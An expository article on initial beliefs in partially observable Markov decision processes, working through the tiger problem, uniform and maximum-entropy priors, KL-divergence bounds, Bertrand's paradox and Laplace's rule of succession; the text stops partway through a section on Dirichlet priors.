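# Initial beliefs in partially observable decision problems: uniform priors, prior sensitivity and robustness

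## Hidden states, beliefs and the starting belief

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that must act without seeing the state of its world. The state changes partly at random and partly in response to the agent's actions, and the agent gets only noisy observations of it. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) first described such problems for discrete states, and operations researchers then developed the theory. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it into artificial intelligence.

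Their opening example is a robot lost in an office building. It might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some small chance of the fifth. To choose its next move well, the robot keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the places it could be, and revises it with each observation. The belief it holds before the first observation, called the prior, has to come from another source, such as an assumption or a record of earlier cases.

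### The model

A POMDP consists of:

- a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- observation probabilities O(s′, a, o), the chance of observing o when action a has led to s′;
- rewards R(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
- an initial distribution b₀ over states.

The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, usually with a discount factor below 1 that gives each later reward less weight than the one before.

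Sources differ in how they treat the initial distribution. Kaelbling and colleagues leave it out of their formal definition, and MIT's *Discrete partially observable domains* (2026), a set of lecture slides, marks it as optional. Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, makes it the first entry in the information on which the agent acts. It can be omitted from the definition because solving a POMDP can yield a rule that gives the best action for every possible belief, so the solver need not know the agent's starting belief. The agent still needs a starting belief to use the rule. Hahsler and Cassandra (2025), in *Pomdp*, describe a software package that uses a uniform distribution unless the user specifies another.

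The symbol b₀ also has two meanings. It can be the distribution that generates the first state or the agent's belief at the start. Textbook results mostly assume that these are the same, and most problems with priors arise when they differ.

### Updating a belief

Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and then observes o. The new belief takes two steps. The agent predicts where the action has left the world, by adding up all the ways of arriving at each state:

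p(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

Then it applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each predicted probability by the chance that this state would have produced the observation, and rescales so that the results sum to 1:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) p(s′) / Σₓ O(x, a, o) p(x)

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four cells in a row, where the third cell is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival and the other three look alike. Moving east works with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the agent west. If a wall at either end blocks the move, the agent stays in place. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each ordinary cell. After one move east, the predicted probabilities are (0.067, 0.300, 0.333, 0.300). The agent sees no goal, so the third entry drops to zero, and rescaling the rest gives (0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45). Another move east without seeing the goal gives (0.10, 0.16, 0, 0.74), so the two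 moves and observations have raised the probability of the fourth cell from 1/3 to 0.74.

Neither formula uses anything earlier than b, which makes computation easier. An agent with the right model and prior also loses nothing by discarding its whole history and keeping only the belief. By the Markov property, earlier states and actions make no difference to the future once the current state is given. The past can therefore affect the future only through what it reveals about the current state, and the belief contains all of that. For each action, the belief determines the expected reward, Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), the probability of each next observation, and the next belief given that observation. The same policy is therefore best for any two agents with the same belief, even if their pasts differ. Krishnamurthy states as a theorem that a deterministic rule from beliefs to actions does as well as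 any rule that uses the full history. The belief also has a fixed size, one number per state, while the history gets longer at every step.

The agent needs all of those numbers. A robot that keeps only its most likely position cannot distinguish a 51 per cent guess from near-certainty, so it cannot tell when it should stop and look at a map.

### The tiger problem

The standard toy example comes from *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994). An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. In the usual version, the reward is +10 for opening the treasure's door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. When the agent listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. After it opens a door, the game resets and the tiger goes behind either door with probability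 1/2.

Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing and only Bayes' rule remains. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability of "right" divided by the probability of "left". Both updated probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels:

new odds = old odds × 0.85/0.15 = old odds × 5.67

for each sound from the right. A sound from the left divides the odds by 5.67. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so "left, right" puts the agent back exactly where it started.

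Suppose two agents hear sounds only from the right. One starts with a probability of 0.5 for "left", and the other starts with 0.99, or odds of 1 to 99 on "right".

| Sounds from the right | P(right), starting from 50/50 | P(right), starting from 0.99 "left" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.91 |

After two sounds, the agents disagree about which door is dangerous. After four, they agree on the side but differ in how sure they are. The confident prior is equivalent to log 99 / log 5.67, or about 2.65 sounds, so it takes that much contrary evidence to bring the belief to 50/50.

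An agent that starts with a wrong 0.99 can correct it with a few extra sounds, losing 1 point for each, but only if it listens, as the table assumes. Hahsler and Cassandra solved a version of the game with four moves and a discount factor of 0.75. From 50/50, the best policy starts by listening and has an expected reward of 0.48. From 0.99 "left", the best policy opens the right-hand door at once and has an expected reward of 9.58. If the tiger is on the right, the agent loses 100 points on its first move, before it hears any of the sounds that would have corrected its belief.

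### The value of a plan and the value of a prior

How much does the prior matter to expected reward? The answer depends on whether the agent's plan stays the same when the prior changes.

Take a fixed plan first, meaning a complete rule from the sounds heard so far to the next action. If the tiger starts on the left, the plan has some expected total reward; if it starts on the right, it has another. The prior only weights the two:

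V_plan(b) = Σₛ b(s) V_plan(s)

So the value of a fixed plan is linear in the prior, which makes it a straight line when there are two states. The slope can differ greatly between plans, as two examples from the endless version of the game show, again with discount 0.75. An agent that listens until one side leads by two sounds, and then opens the other door, has an expected value of 1.93 wherever the tiger is, so an error in the prior does not change it. An agent that opens the right-hand door immediately, and plays well after the reset, has an expected value of 10 + 0.75 × 1.93 = 11.45 if the tiger is on the left and −98.55 if it is on the right. The value of this second plan rises by 1.1 for each percentage point of prior probability that the tiger is on the left.

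This works only if the plan is a rule about sounds. "Open a door once the belief passes 0.95" is a rule about beliefs, and it produces different actions after the same sounds when the prior changes, so it amounts to a different plan for each prior. Its value need not be linear in the prior.

The optimal value V*(b) is what the agent gets by choosing the best plan for each prior, so it is the highest of all these lines at every point. The highest of a set of straight lines is a convex curve. To see why, let b be a mixture with weight λ on a prior b₁ and 1 − λ on a prior b₂. Whatever plan is best for b has a value of λV_plan(b₁) + (1 − λ)V_plan(b₂), and neither term can beat the optimum for its own prior. Hence

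V*(b) ≤ λV*(b₁) + (1 − λ)V*(b₂)

In plain terms, an agent never loses, on average, by finding out before it starts which of the two priors applies. For the tiger the optimal value looks like this, with the prior probability of "left" along the bottom and expected reward up the side:

```
11 |*                                                 *
10 |
 9 | *                                               *
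 8 |
 7 |  *                                             *
 6 |   *                                           *
 5 |    **                                       **
 4 |      ***                                 ***
 3 |         ***                           ***
 2 |            ***************************
 1 |
 0 +---------------------------------------------------
    0                      0.5                       1
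```

An agent that knows where the tiger is can expect a reward of 11.45, while one with a 50/50 belief can expect 1.93. The difference, 9.52, is the most reward the uncertain agent should give up to learn the tiger's position before the game begins.

The curve has nine straight pieces, each belonging to one plan. The right-hand half follows, where p is the prior probability of "left". The other half is its mirror image. A "lead" is the number of sounds from one side minus the number from the other.

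| p | Lead of "left" sounds before opening the right door | Lead of "right" sounds before opening the left door | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 to 0.641 | 2 | 2 | 1.93 |
| 0.641 to 0.761 | 2 | 3 | 3.55p − 0.34 |
| 0.761 to 0.910 | 1 | 3 | 17.37p − 10.85 |
| 0.910 to 0.947 | 1 | 4 | 18.96p − 12.30 |
| 0.947 to 1 | opens at once | – | 110p − 98.55 |

When the prior favours one side more strongly, the agent needs fewer sounds to settle on that side and more to settle on the other. Any prior between 0.36 and 0.64 leads to the same behaviour as 50/50, so a moderate error in the prior does no harm here. Once the prior exceeds 0.947, the agent no longer listens.

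Hahsler and Cassandra's published solution has five lines, while this table implies nine, because the solver computed the best plan only at beliefs that some sequence of sounds can produce from a 50/50 prior. Hahsler and Kamalzadeh list these 25 beliefs in *pomdp*. The five lines are exact at those beliefs but can fall short elsewhere, by up to 0.34 near p = 0.74. The loss is small in this game, but a problem described as solved may be solved only for the beliefs reachable from one particular prior.

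With a finite number of moves there are finitely many plans, so the optimal value function consists of finitely many linear pieces. Kaelbling and colleagues note that with infinitely many moves the function stays convex but may need infinitely many pieces. Krishnamurthy minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, which makes the function concave.

### How far apart two priors are

Total variation distance can measure how wrong a prior is. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For the priors (0.5, 0.5) and (0.99, 0.01), it is (0.49 + 0.49)/2 = 0.49. Some papers leave out the half. *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues, 2016) uses the full sum to measure what a robot has learned,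 which would give 0.98 here.

KL divergence compares the ratios of probabilities instead of their differences. KL(b || b′) is the average, under b, of log(b/b′). With natural logarithms, taking the 50/50 prior as b and the confident one as b′ gives 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) = 1.61. Swapping them gives 0.64. The order matters because the divergence increases sharply when b′ assigns a small probability to a state that is likely under b, and much less when b assigns a small probability to a state that is likely under b′.

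In the extreme case, the small probability is zero. A prior covers the truth if it gives positive probability to every state that the true distribution allows. If the tiger is really placed at random, a prior of (0.99, 0.01) covers the truth and a prior of (1, 0) does not. These priors are only 0.01 apart in total variation, but an agent with the first can recover after four sounds, while an agent with the second never can, because multiplying odds of zero by 5.67 always gives zero. KL divergence reflects this difference, since KL((0.5, 0.5) || (1, 0)) is infinite. Coverage is not symmetric, since the uniform prior covers a true distribution of (1, 0), with a KL divergence of log 2 = 0.69.

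### A wrong prior and a wrong model

An agent can also be wrong about how its world works. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that an agent's beliefs match the true probabilities of the states because it computes them from correct transition and observation models. The prior must also be correct, but errors in the prior and errors in the models have different effects.

In the tiger problem, a wrong prior affects an agent's beliefs only until a door opens. If one agent starts at 50/50 and another at 0.99, their odds differ by a factor of 99, and listening doesn't change that factor. Once a door opens, the transition probabilities determine the tiger's new position and both agents return to 50/50, though the wrong prior may already have led to a 100-point loss.

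A wrong sensor model introduces a new error with every observation. Suppose that listening is 65 per cent accurate but the agent believes it is 85 per cent accurate. Each sound should multiply the odds by 1.86, but the agent multiplies them by 5.67. Starting from a correct 50/50 prior, after a lead of two sounds its belief is 0.97 when it should be 0.78. Opening a door at 0.78 has an expected immediate reward of about −15. The error in the odds compounds as the lead grows. Kaelbling and colleagues found that an agent which knows its hearing is 65 per cent accurate waits for a lead of five.

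The boundary between the two kinds of error depends on what the state includes. Chen and colleagues treat an unknown constant, such as the mass of a pendulum's link or the temperament of another driver, as a hidden variable with its own prior. A mistaken view of the dynamics then becomes a mistaken prior over a larger set of states, which the agent can correct by observation if the prior covers the true value.

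## What a uniform prior assumes and what it guarantees

A uniform prior gives each of S possible states probability 1/S, so, like many other priors, it rules none of them out. Two classical arguments support it as the right choice for an agent that knows nothing about its starting state, but both have well-known weaknesses. The uniform prior also satisfies two inequalities that hold whether or not these arguments succeed.

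### The argument from indifference

Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), defined a probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible ones. The cases must be "equally possible", meaning that we are equally undecided about them. He imagined three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white. Someone who draws from urn C without knowing which urn is which should give black a probability of 1/3, or 1/2 if they know that urn A holds white balls. The urns are the same in both cases, so the probability describes what the person knows.

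The economist John Maynard Keynes gave this reasoning its modern name, the principle of indifference, and worked out what it needs. Applied to a list of states, the argument in Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) comes to this:

1. Exactly one of the S states is the true one.
2. Whatever relevant evidence the agent has about one state, it has evidence of the same form about every other.
3. No state on the list divides into further possibilities of the same kind.
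4. Evidence of the same form justifies equal probabilities.

It follows that each state has probability 1/S.

The premise about evidence requires a judgement about which differences between the options matter. Keynes's example is an urn of black and white balls. We normally assume that colour doesn't affect which ball is drawn, but it has a large effect if the black balls are iron, the white ones are tin and we draw with a magnet. The two doors in the tiger problem also differ, since one is on the left and the other on the right. Starting at 50/50 means judging that this difference doesn't affect where the tiger is placed.

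Keynes also doubted that every pair of probabilities can be compared. If some pairs cannot be, then having no reason to think one state more likely than another does not show that they are equally likely.

### The argument from maximum entropy

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, started from the requirement that two people with the same information should assign the same prior. He wanted a rule that would turn information into a single prior, and he restricted it to "testable" information, meaning statements that any proposed prior clearly satisfies or violates. For example, "The state is one of these four" is testable, but "Jones was pleased to hear that the number might be large" is not.

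The rule uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) log b(s)

Entropy is zero when b is certain of one state. Jaynes relied on a theorem of Claude Shannon that singles out this formula as the measure of uncertainty for discrete distributions. To include the stated information in the prior and assume as little else as possible, the agent should choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits that information. If the agent knows only the list of states, that distribution is uniform.

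The maximum-entropy prior is usually not uniform when the designer knows more than the set of possible states. Suppose a robot starts in one of four cells, numbered 1 to 4, and the designer knows only that the average starting cell in earlier runs was 3. The maximum-entropy prior is then (0.12, 0.18, 0.28, 0.42). A designer who cites Jaynes for a uniform prior is therefore claiming to have no testable information that would favour some states over others.

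Jaynes supported the rule with a counting argument. If a tiger is placed behind one of two doors 200 times, an even split can occur in about 200 billion times as many orders as a split of 150 to 50. For long sequences, the logarithm of the number of orders is roughly the number of placements times the entropy, so the distribution with the highest entropy can come about in the most ways.

But this count gives every order the same weight, so it still relies on indifference, applied to sequences instead of states. According to Jaynes, observed frequencies should match the maximum-entropy prediction only if the information includes every constraint that operates in the experiment. He gave the example of nineteenth-century physics, where such a calculation produced the wrong heat capacities because nobody yet knew that energy comes in discrete levels. So at best the two arguments show that 50/50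 is the fair summary of not knowing, and neither gives a reason to expect that a zookeeper uses both doors equally often.

### The log S bound

Write u for the uniform prior and b for any other distribution over the same states. From the definition of KL divergence,

KL(b || u) = Σₛ b(s) log(S b(s)) = log S − H(b) ≤ log S

The inequality holds because entropy is never negative. KL divergence is never negative either, so the same line shows that no distribution has an entropy above log S and that only the uniform one reaches it. The uniform prior's divergence from the truth is at most log S, which is 0.69 for two states and 6.9 for a thousand. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour use this bound in *The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems* to limit the error in a belief that an agent tracks with an imperfect model.

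Now take any prior q whose smallest probability is m:

KL(b || q) = Σₛ b(s) log b(s) + Σₛ b(s) log(1/q(s)) ≤ log(1/m)

The first sum is never positive, and the second is an average of numbers no larger than log(1/m). The two sides are equal when b puts all its probability on the state that is least likely under q, so the worst case is exactly log(1/m). The S probabilities in q add up to 1, so the smallest, m, is at most 1/S, and it equals 1/S only if they are all the same. The uniform prior is therefore the only one whose worst case is as low as log S.

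Its lead over other priors can be small, as these four priors over 1,000 states show.

| Prior over 1,000 states | Smallest probability | Worst-case KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| Half on one favourite state, half spread evenly over all | 0.0005 | 7.6 |
| One state at one in a million, the rest equal | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| One state ruled out, the rest equal | 0 | infinite |

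The prior with a favourite state is about 0.5 from uniform in total variation, but its worst case is only 0.7 higher than uniform's. The prior that gives one state a probability of one in a million is within 0.001 of uniform, but its worst case is twice uniform's. So a prior can be far from uniform and have nearly the same guarantee, as long as it doesn't give any state a tiny probability. The confident tiger prior from the previous section, 0.99 on "left", has a worst case of log 100, or 4.6.

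The smallest probability in the prior also links total variation distance to KL divergence. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that if every probability in q exceeds some m below 1/2, then KL(b || q) is at most twice the total variation distance multiplied by log(1/m). A prior that is close to the truth in total variation is then also close in KL divergence. Without a lower bound on the probabilities, this can fail completely, as the last row of the table shows.

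A limit on the KL divergence between the correct prior and an agent's prior also limits the agent's total prediction error. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) uses an identity that implies this. Suppose two agents share a correct model, and one of them has the correct prior. Each observation lowers the expected divergence between their beliefs by exactly the divergence between their predictions of that observation, and state transitions never raise it. The expected total prediction error therefore can't exceed the starting divergence. For an agent that starts with a uniform prior over 1,000 states, that total is at most 6.9 nats, however long the agent runs.

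### The factor-S bound

No probability exceeds 1, so for every state

b(s) ≤ 1 = S u(s)

Suppose a fixed plan has a loss ℓ(s) in each state, never negative, and that its average loss under the uniform prior is L. Then its average loss under any other prior satisfies

Σₛ b(s) ℓ(s) ≤ S Σₛ u(s) ℓ(s) = S L

The loss can reach this limit exactly, for example when the agent opens the right-hand door in the tiger problem. If loss is measured from the best possible reward of 10, opening that door loses 0 when the tiger is on the left and 110 when it is on the right, so the average loss under a 50/50 prior is 55. If the tiger is certainly on the right, the loss is 110, which equals the limit of 2 × 55.

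With many states, the guarantee helps only when the average loss is very small. If a robot starts in one of 1,000 rooms and its plan's chance of failure, averaged over the rooms, is 1 in 100,000, then its chance of failure is at most 1 in 100 wherever it starts. If the average is 2 in 1,000, the formula gives a limit of 2, which doesn't help because a probability can't exceed 1. No useful limit is possible in this case, since the plan might fail every time in two of the rooms.

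For a prior q with smallest probability m, the factor is 1/m instead of S. The uniform prior has the lowest factor because it has the largest possible m. For the prior with 0.99 on "left", the factor is 100.

A policy that is optimal for the uniform prior can be more than S times worse than optimal under another prior. One example is a tiger game with a single move, where the agent may open a door or listen but cannot later use what it hears.

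| Action | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right | Average at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Open right door | 10 | −100 | −45 |
| Open left door | −100 | 10 | −45 |

In the tiger problem, listening is the best action at a 50/50 belief, so an agent that listens matches the optimum. If the tiger is certainly on the left, the best action is to open the right-hand door, and an agent that listens scores 11 points below the optimum. Because the agent's loss under the uniform prior is zero, no constant multiple of it can bound the loss under other priors.

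The factor-S bound compares two averages of the same list of losses. It doesn't apply to the shortfall from the optimum, because the best policy changes with the prior, and the losses measured against it change too. The argument works if the agent is instead compared with one that sees the state. Listening falls 11 points short of that agent wherever the tiger is, so L is 11 and the limit of 22 holds. The limit holds in general because an agent that is unsure of the state can't expect to beat one that sees it. But it is of little use unless the uniform-prior policy does almost as well as a policy that sees the state, which it usually doesn't when information is valuable.

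### Splitting a state

The main objection to uniform priors is that they depend on how the designer divides the world into states. Suppose the designer of the tiger game splits "left" by the tiger's posture and lists three states: left-sitting, left-standing and right. Posture affects neither the sounds nor the rewards, so this is the same game. But a uniform prior now gives each state 1/3, so the probability that the tiger is on the left rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

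In the one-move game, this doesn't change the agent's choice. Opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of −27, so listening is still better. With ten left-hand states, however, the probability of "left" is 10/11 and the expected reward from opening the right-hand door rises to 0. Listening gives −1, so the agent now opens the door, even though only the number of listed states has changed.

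In the endless game with a discount factor of 0.75, a single split is enough to change behaviour. After hearing the tiger on the right two more times than on the left, the 50/50 agent opens the left door, while the agent with three states listens again. The table gives the policy for several splits and each policy's expected reward if the tiger's true probability of being on each side is 1/2.

| Left-hand states | Prior probability of "left" | Policy until a door opens | Expected reward |
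|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Opens a door after a lead of 2 from the other side | 1.93 |
| 2 | 0.67 | As above, but needs a lead of 3 to open the left door | 1.43 |
| 4 | 0.80 | Needs a lead of 1 to open the right door, 3 to open the left | −2.17 |
| 19 | 0.95 | Opens the right door at once | −43.55 |

Real state lists are often unevenly divided. A robot's map may use 10-centimetre cells in a laboratory, where the robot has to steer around benches, and one-metre cells in the corridor. A uniform prior over cells then makes a square metre of laboratory 100 times as likely as a square metre of corridor, even though nobody chose the cell sizes to express where the robot is likely to be.

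The probabilities that indifference gives depend on how the cases are divided, which is an old difficulty. Laplace discusses a calculation by the mathematician Jean d'Alembert of the chance of throwing heads at least once in two tosses. The player can stop if the first toss is heads, which leaves three cases: heads, tails then heads, and tails twice. Two of the three are favourable, so indifference gives 2/3. Counting all four sequences of two tosses gives 3/4. Laplace chose 3/4 because "heads at once" combines two of the four sequences. His argument assumes that the four sequences are equally likely, which is knowledge about coins.

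In Keynes's example, we know nothing about the areas or populations of the countries where a man might live. If we treat the alternatives as equally likely, he is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. The same reasoning makes him as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. This contradicts the first two judgments, which together make the British Isles twice as likely as France.

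Keynes's remedy is to require that no alternative divide into others of the same kind. This resolves the case of the sitting and standing tigers, because "right" also divides into two postures, and listing all four combinations returns the probability of "left" to 1/2. Suppose, however, that there are two cages behind the left door and one behind the right. A uniform prior over doors gives "left" a probability of 1/2, while a uniform prior over cages gives it 2/3. Both priors meet Keynes's requirement, since a door does not divide into doors or a cage into cages. Keynes could answer that the number of cages is relevant evidence, but how relevant it is depends on whether the zookeeper picks a door or a cage, which is an empirical question.

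The log S bound also depends on how the states are listed. A uniform prior over the three cages has a worst case of log 3, or 1.10. If only the door matters to the agent, a prior of 1/4 on each left-hand cage and 1/2 on the right-hand one is safer. Its worst case is log 2 for the door, but log 4 for the exact cage. A designer who wants the guarantee therefore has to decide whether it should apply to the door or the exact cage.

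### Continuous states

A continuous quantity has no natural list of possibilities to start from. Keynes, borrowing from the physiologist Johannes von Kries, considers a substance whose specific volume lies between 1 and 3. A uniform prior over volume gives the range from 1 to 2 a probability of 1/2. But density is the reciprocal of volume, and a uniform prior over density gives that same range of volumes a probability of 3/4. A robot faces the same problem if it knows only that another vehicle is moving at between 1 and 3 metres per second. It can have a uniform prior over the vehicle's speed or over the time the vehicle takes to cover a metre, but not over both.

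The best-known case is a puzzle by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Draw a chord at random in a circle. What is the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, sets out the three standard answers:

- Fix one end of the chord and choose its direction uniformly. A third of the directions give a long chord, so the answer is 1/3.
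- Choose a radius, and then a point on it uniformly as the chord's midpoint. Chords nearer the centre than half the radius are long, so the answer is 1/2.
- Choose the midpoint uniformly over the area of the circle. The midpoints of long chords fill an inner circle with a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

The guarantees for finite lists disappear here too. If an interval is divided into S cells, the worst case is log S, which grows without limit as the cells shrink. On an unbounded or countably infinite set there may be no uniform distribution, since equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity. Statisticians sometimes still use priors with an infinite total, called "improper" priors. For this to work, *The Bayesian Way* (2025) requires the likelihood of the data, weighted by the prior and added up over all parameter values, to be finite. This condition always holds for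 a proper prior but must be checked for an improper one.

### Symmetry and reference priors

Jaynes's reply was to replace indifference between events with indifference between problems. If two versions of a problem differ only in ways that the agent knows nothing about, they should have the same prior. Suppose two observers are equally ignorant of the rate at which some event occurs, and their watches run at different speeds. For their priors to have the same form, the density must be proportional to 1/rate. The same rule applied to the vehicle gives a speed of between 1 and 2 metres per second a probability of 0.63, whether the robot thinks in speeds or in times. (The limits of 1 and 3 spoil the symmetry slightly, as they already say something about the scale.)

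In the tiger problem, swapping the doors should leave an ignorant agent's problem unchanged, so each door gets probability 1/2 no matter how many of the tiger's postures the designer lists as separate states. This is better than counting states because the designer has to name a symmetry and defend it.

Symmetry does not always lead to a uniform prior. For an unknown probability of success θ, such as the chance that a robot's motor responds to a command, Jaynes derived a density proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is highest near 0 and 1. He reinterpreted the uniform prior as the belief of someone who has already seen one success and one failure. After a single success, the uniform prior gives a 2/3 chance of success on the next trial. With Jaynes's prior, the updated belief fails the condition in *The Bayesian Way*, and its weight is concentrated overwhelmingly at certain success. Jaynes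 thought this suited a chemist who finds that one sample of an unknown compound dissolves in water and infers that every sample will, but it is less suitable for a motor with a loose wire, which may respond to one command and not the next.

Jaynes also claimed to have solved Bertrand's puzzle. He argued that the answer should not depend on the circle's orientation, size or position, because the question does not specify them. If rotation and changes of scale do not affect the distribution of midpoints, the probability of a long chord is (1/2)^q for some constant q. Independence from position then fixes q at 1, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes threw straws at a circle on the floor and found that the chords fitted this distribution.

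Drory showed that the mathematical form of the condition on position depends on using falling straws to pick the chords. A straw falls without regard to the circle, so moving the circle moves the chord's midpoint in a particular way. With other procedures for picking a chord, the same three symmetries give 1/3 or 1/4. For an agent, the corresponding procedure is the process that sets the first state, and a designer who knew that process would not need a principle of indifference.

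Reference priors, which José Bernardo proposed in 1979, are the priors under which a long run of observations is expected to change the belief most, as measured by KL divergence. They don't rely on symmetry, so in the case of the sitting and standing tigers, the prior depends on what listening can reveal. If posture has no effect on the sounds, listening can reveal only the door, and the expected change is greatest when each door has probability 1/2. If a standing tiger sounds different from a sitting one, enough listening reveals all three states, and the expected change is greatest when each state has probability 1/3, which puts "left" back at 2/3. A reference prior thus ignores distinctions that the agent can't observe and counts every distinction that it can, so a better microphone can change the prior probability of each door even though it has no effect on where the tiger is.

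None of these methods gives a unique prior for every state of ignorance. Jaynes accepted that a problem with too few symmetries leaves the prior partly undetermined. His textbook chapter *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2012) calls the task of turning ignorance into a prior the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

### Ignorance or a computational device

These objections apply to a uniform prior that is meant to describe what an agent knows. Some algorithms use a uniform belief for other purposes. Golowich and colleagues assume that the planner knows the model and the true initial distribution, but partway through a run their algorithm discards earlier history and restarts from a uniform belief instead.

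Their proof needs only the two inequalities. Whatever the true belief is at that moment, its divergence from uniform is at most log S, and no state's true probability is more than S times its uniform probability. The second inequality limits the effect of unlucky observations later. The largest ratio between the true and approximate probabilities starts at no more than S, and observations do not raise it on average, so the chance that it ever exceeds 100 S is at most 1 in 100.

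Used this way, the uniform belief could be replaced by many others with little loss. A belief that gives every state at least half the uniform probability adds at most log 2 to the starting divergence. The division into states also matters less. Going from two tiger states to three raises the bound from 0.69 to 1.10, whereas for an agent that took its prior literally, the same change affected which door it opened and when.

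The default uniform start in Hahsler and Cassandra's software can be used to describe where the system begins or just to supply a belief that later observations can correct. Someone who uses it as a description should be able to defend the particular list of states. For someone who only needs a correctable belief, the list matters mainly because of its length, S. They need to check whether the agent will observe enough to make up for a divergence of log S before it has to make a high-stakes decision.

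## Uniform over states, over models or over histories

An agent can use observations to correct a uniform belief over hidden states only because it knows how likely each state is to produce each observation. An agent that lacks this knowledge needs a prior over something larger than states, such as possible models of its world or possible histories of observations. A prior can be uniform over any of these, but in some cases an agent that starts with a uniform prior never learns anything.

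### Uniform over histories

Take an agent that watches a string of ones and zeros and predicts the next bit. Suppose its prior gives every string of n bits the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ. After any history h of n bits,

P(next bit is 1 | h) = P(h, then 1) / P(h) = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ / 2⁻ⁿ = 1/2

The prediction is 1/2 after a hundred ones, after a hundred zeros and after any mixture.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met this problem in *On Inductive Logic* (1945), while looking for a measure of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. He considered giving equal weight to every complete description of the world, a measure he later wrote as m†. If the first 100 of 101 things all have a property, this measure gives the last one a probability of 1/2 of having it too, the same as if none of the 100 did. Carnap rejected the measure because past experience would never affect the expectations of anyone who used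 it.

This prior is equivalent to certainty that a fair coin produces the bits, although it looks like ignorance. Before any bits are observed, it already assigns a probability of more than 0.99 to seeing between 450 and 550 ones in the first 1,000.

A designer could make the same mistake in the tiger problem by giving equal probability to every combination of a tiger position and a string of sounds. Whatever the agent hears, half of the remaining combinations have the tiger on the left, so it never has a reason to open a door and listens forever. With a discount factor of 0.75, its total reward is −4, compared with 1.93 under the usual model.

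### Uniform over an unknown bias

Now suppose the agent believes that each bit is a one with the same unknown probability θ, and that its prior is uniform over θ. The probability of a particular string with k ones in n bits is

∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ = k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!

To predict the next bit, divide the same expression for k + 1 ones in n + 1 bits by this one:

[(k + 1)!(n − k)! / (n + 2)!] × [(n + 1)! / (k!(n − k)!)] = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

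This is Laplace's rule of succession. After 100 ones in a row, it gives another one a probability of 101/102, or 0.99.

There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) strings with k ones, and multiplying this by the probability of each string gives 1/(n + 1). So a uniform prior over the bias makes every number of ones equally likely, and strings that are nearly all ones or all zeros each get more weight because fewer strings have the same number of ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* works through a case with four individuals, which correspond to four bits here.

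| Ones in four bits | Number of strings | Probability of each string, uniform over histories | Probability of each string, uniform over the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

After three ones, the first prior makes the strings 1111 and 1110 equally likely. The second makes 1111 four times as likely as 1110, so the agent predicts another one with probability 4/5.

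Carnap preferred the second kind of prior, but he thought that only its consequences could justify it, not indifference. He also corrected Laplace's rule for cases with more than two outcomes. If a ball can be any of four colours, applying Laplace's rule to each colour separately gives each a probability of 1/2 before any draw, so the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. Carnap's version adds 1 to the count for each colour and 4 to the total, so each colour starts at 1/4.

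The log S bound from the previous section measures how much the choice matters. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so a uniform prior over them limits the total prediction error to n log 2. The agent reaches this limit if every bit is a one, with an error of log 2 on each bit and a total of 69.3 nats after 100 bits. A uniform prior over the bias gives every string at least 1/(n + 1) of its true probability, whatever the true θ. The expected total error is therefore at most log(n + 1), or 4.6 nats after 100 bits.

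The second prior also misses the pattern when bits alternate, because the fraction of ones stays near half and so does the prediction. To notice the pattern, an agent must let the probability of the next bit depend on the current one, with a separate uniform prior for each case. Once it has seen each change (0 to 1 and 1 to 0) 50 times, it predicts the next change with probability 51/52. This agent is learning transition probabilities, as an agent in an unfamiliar POMDP must.

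### How strong a flat Dirichlet prior is

The usual prior for a row of transition probabilities is the Dirichlet distribution. For a probability vector p = (p₁, …, p_S), its density is proportional to

p₁^(φ₁−1) × … × p_S^(φ_S−1)

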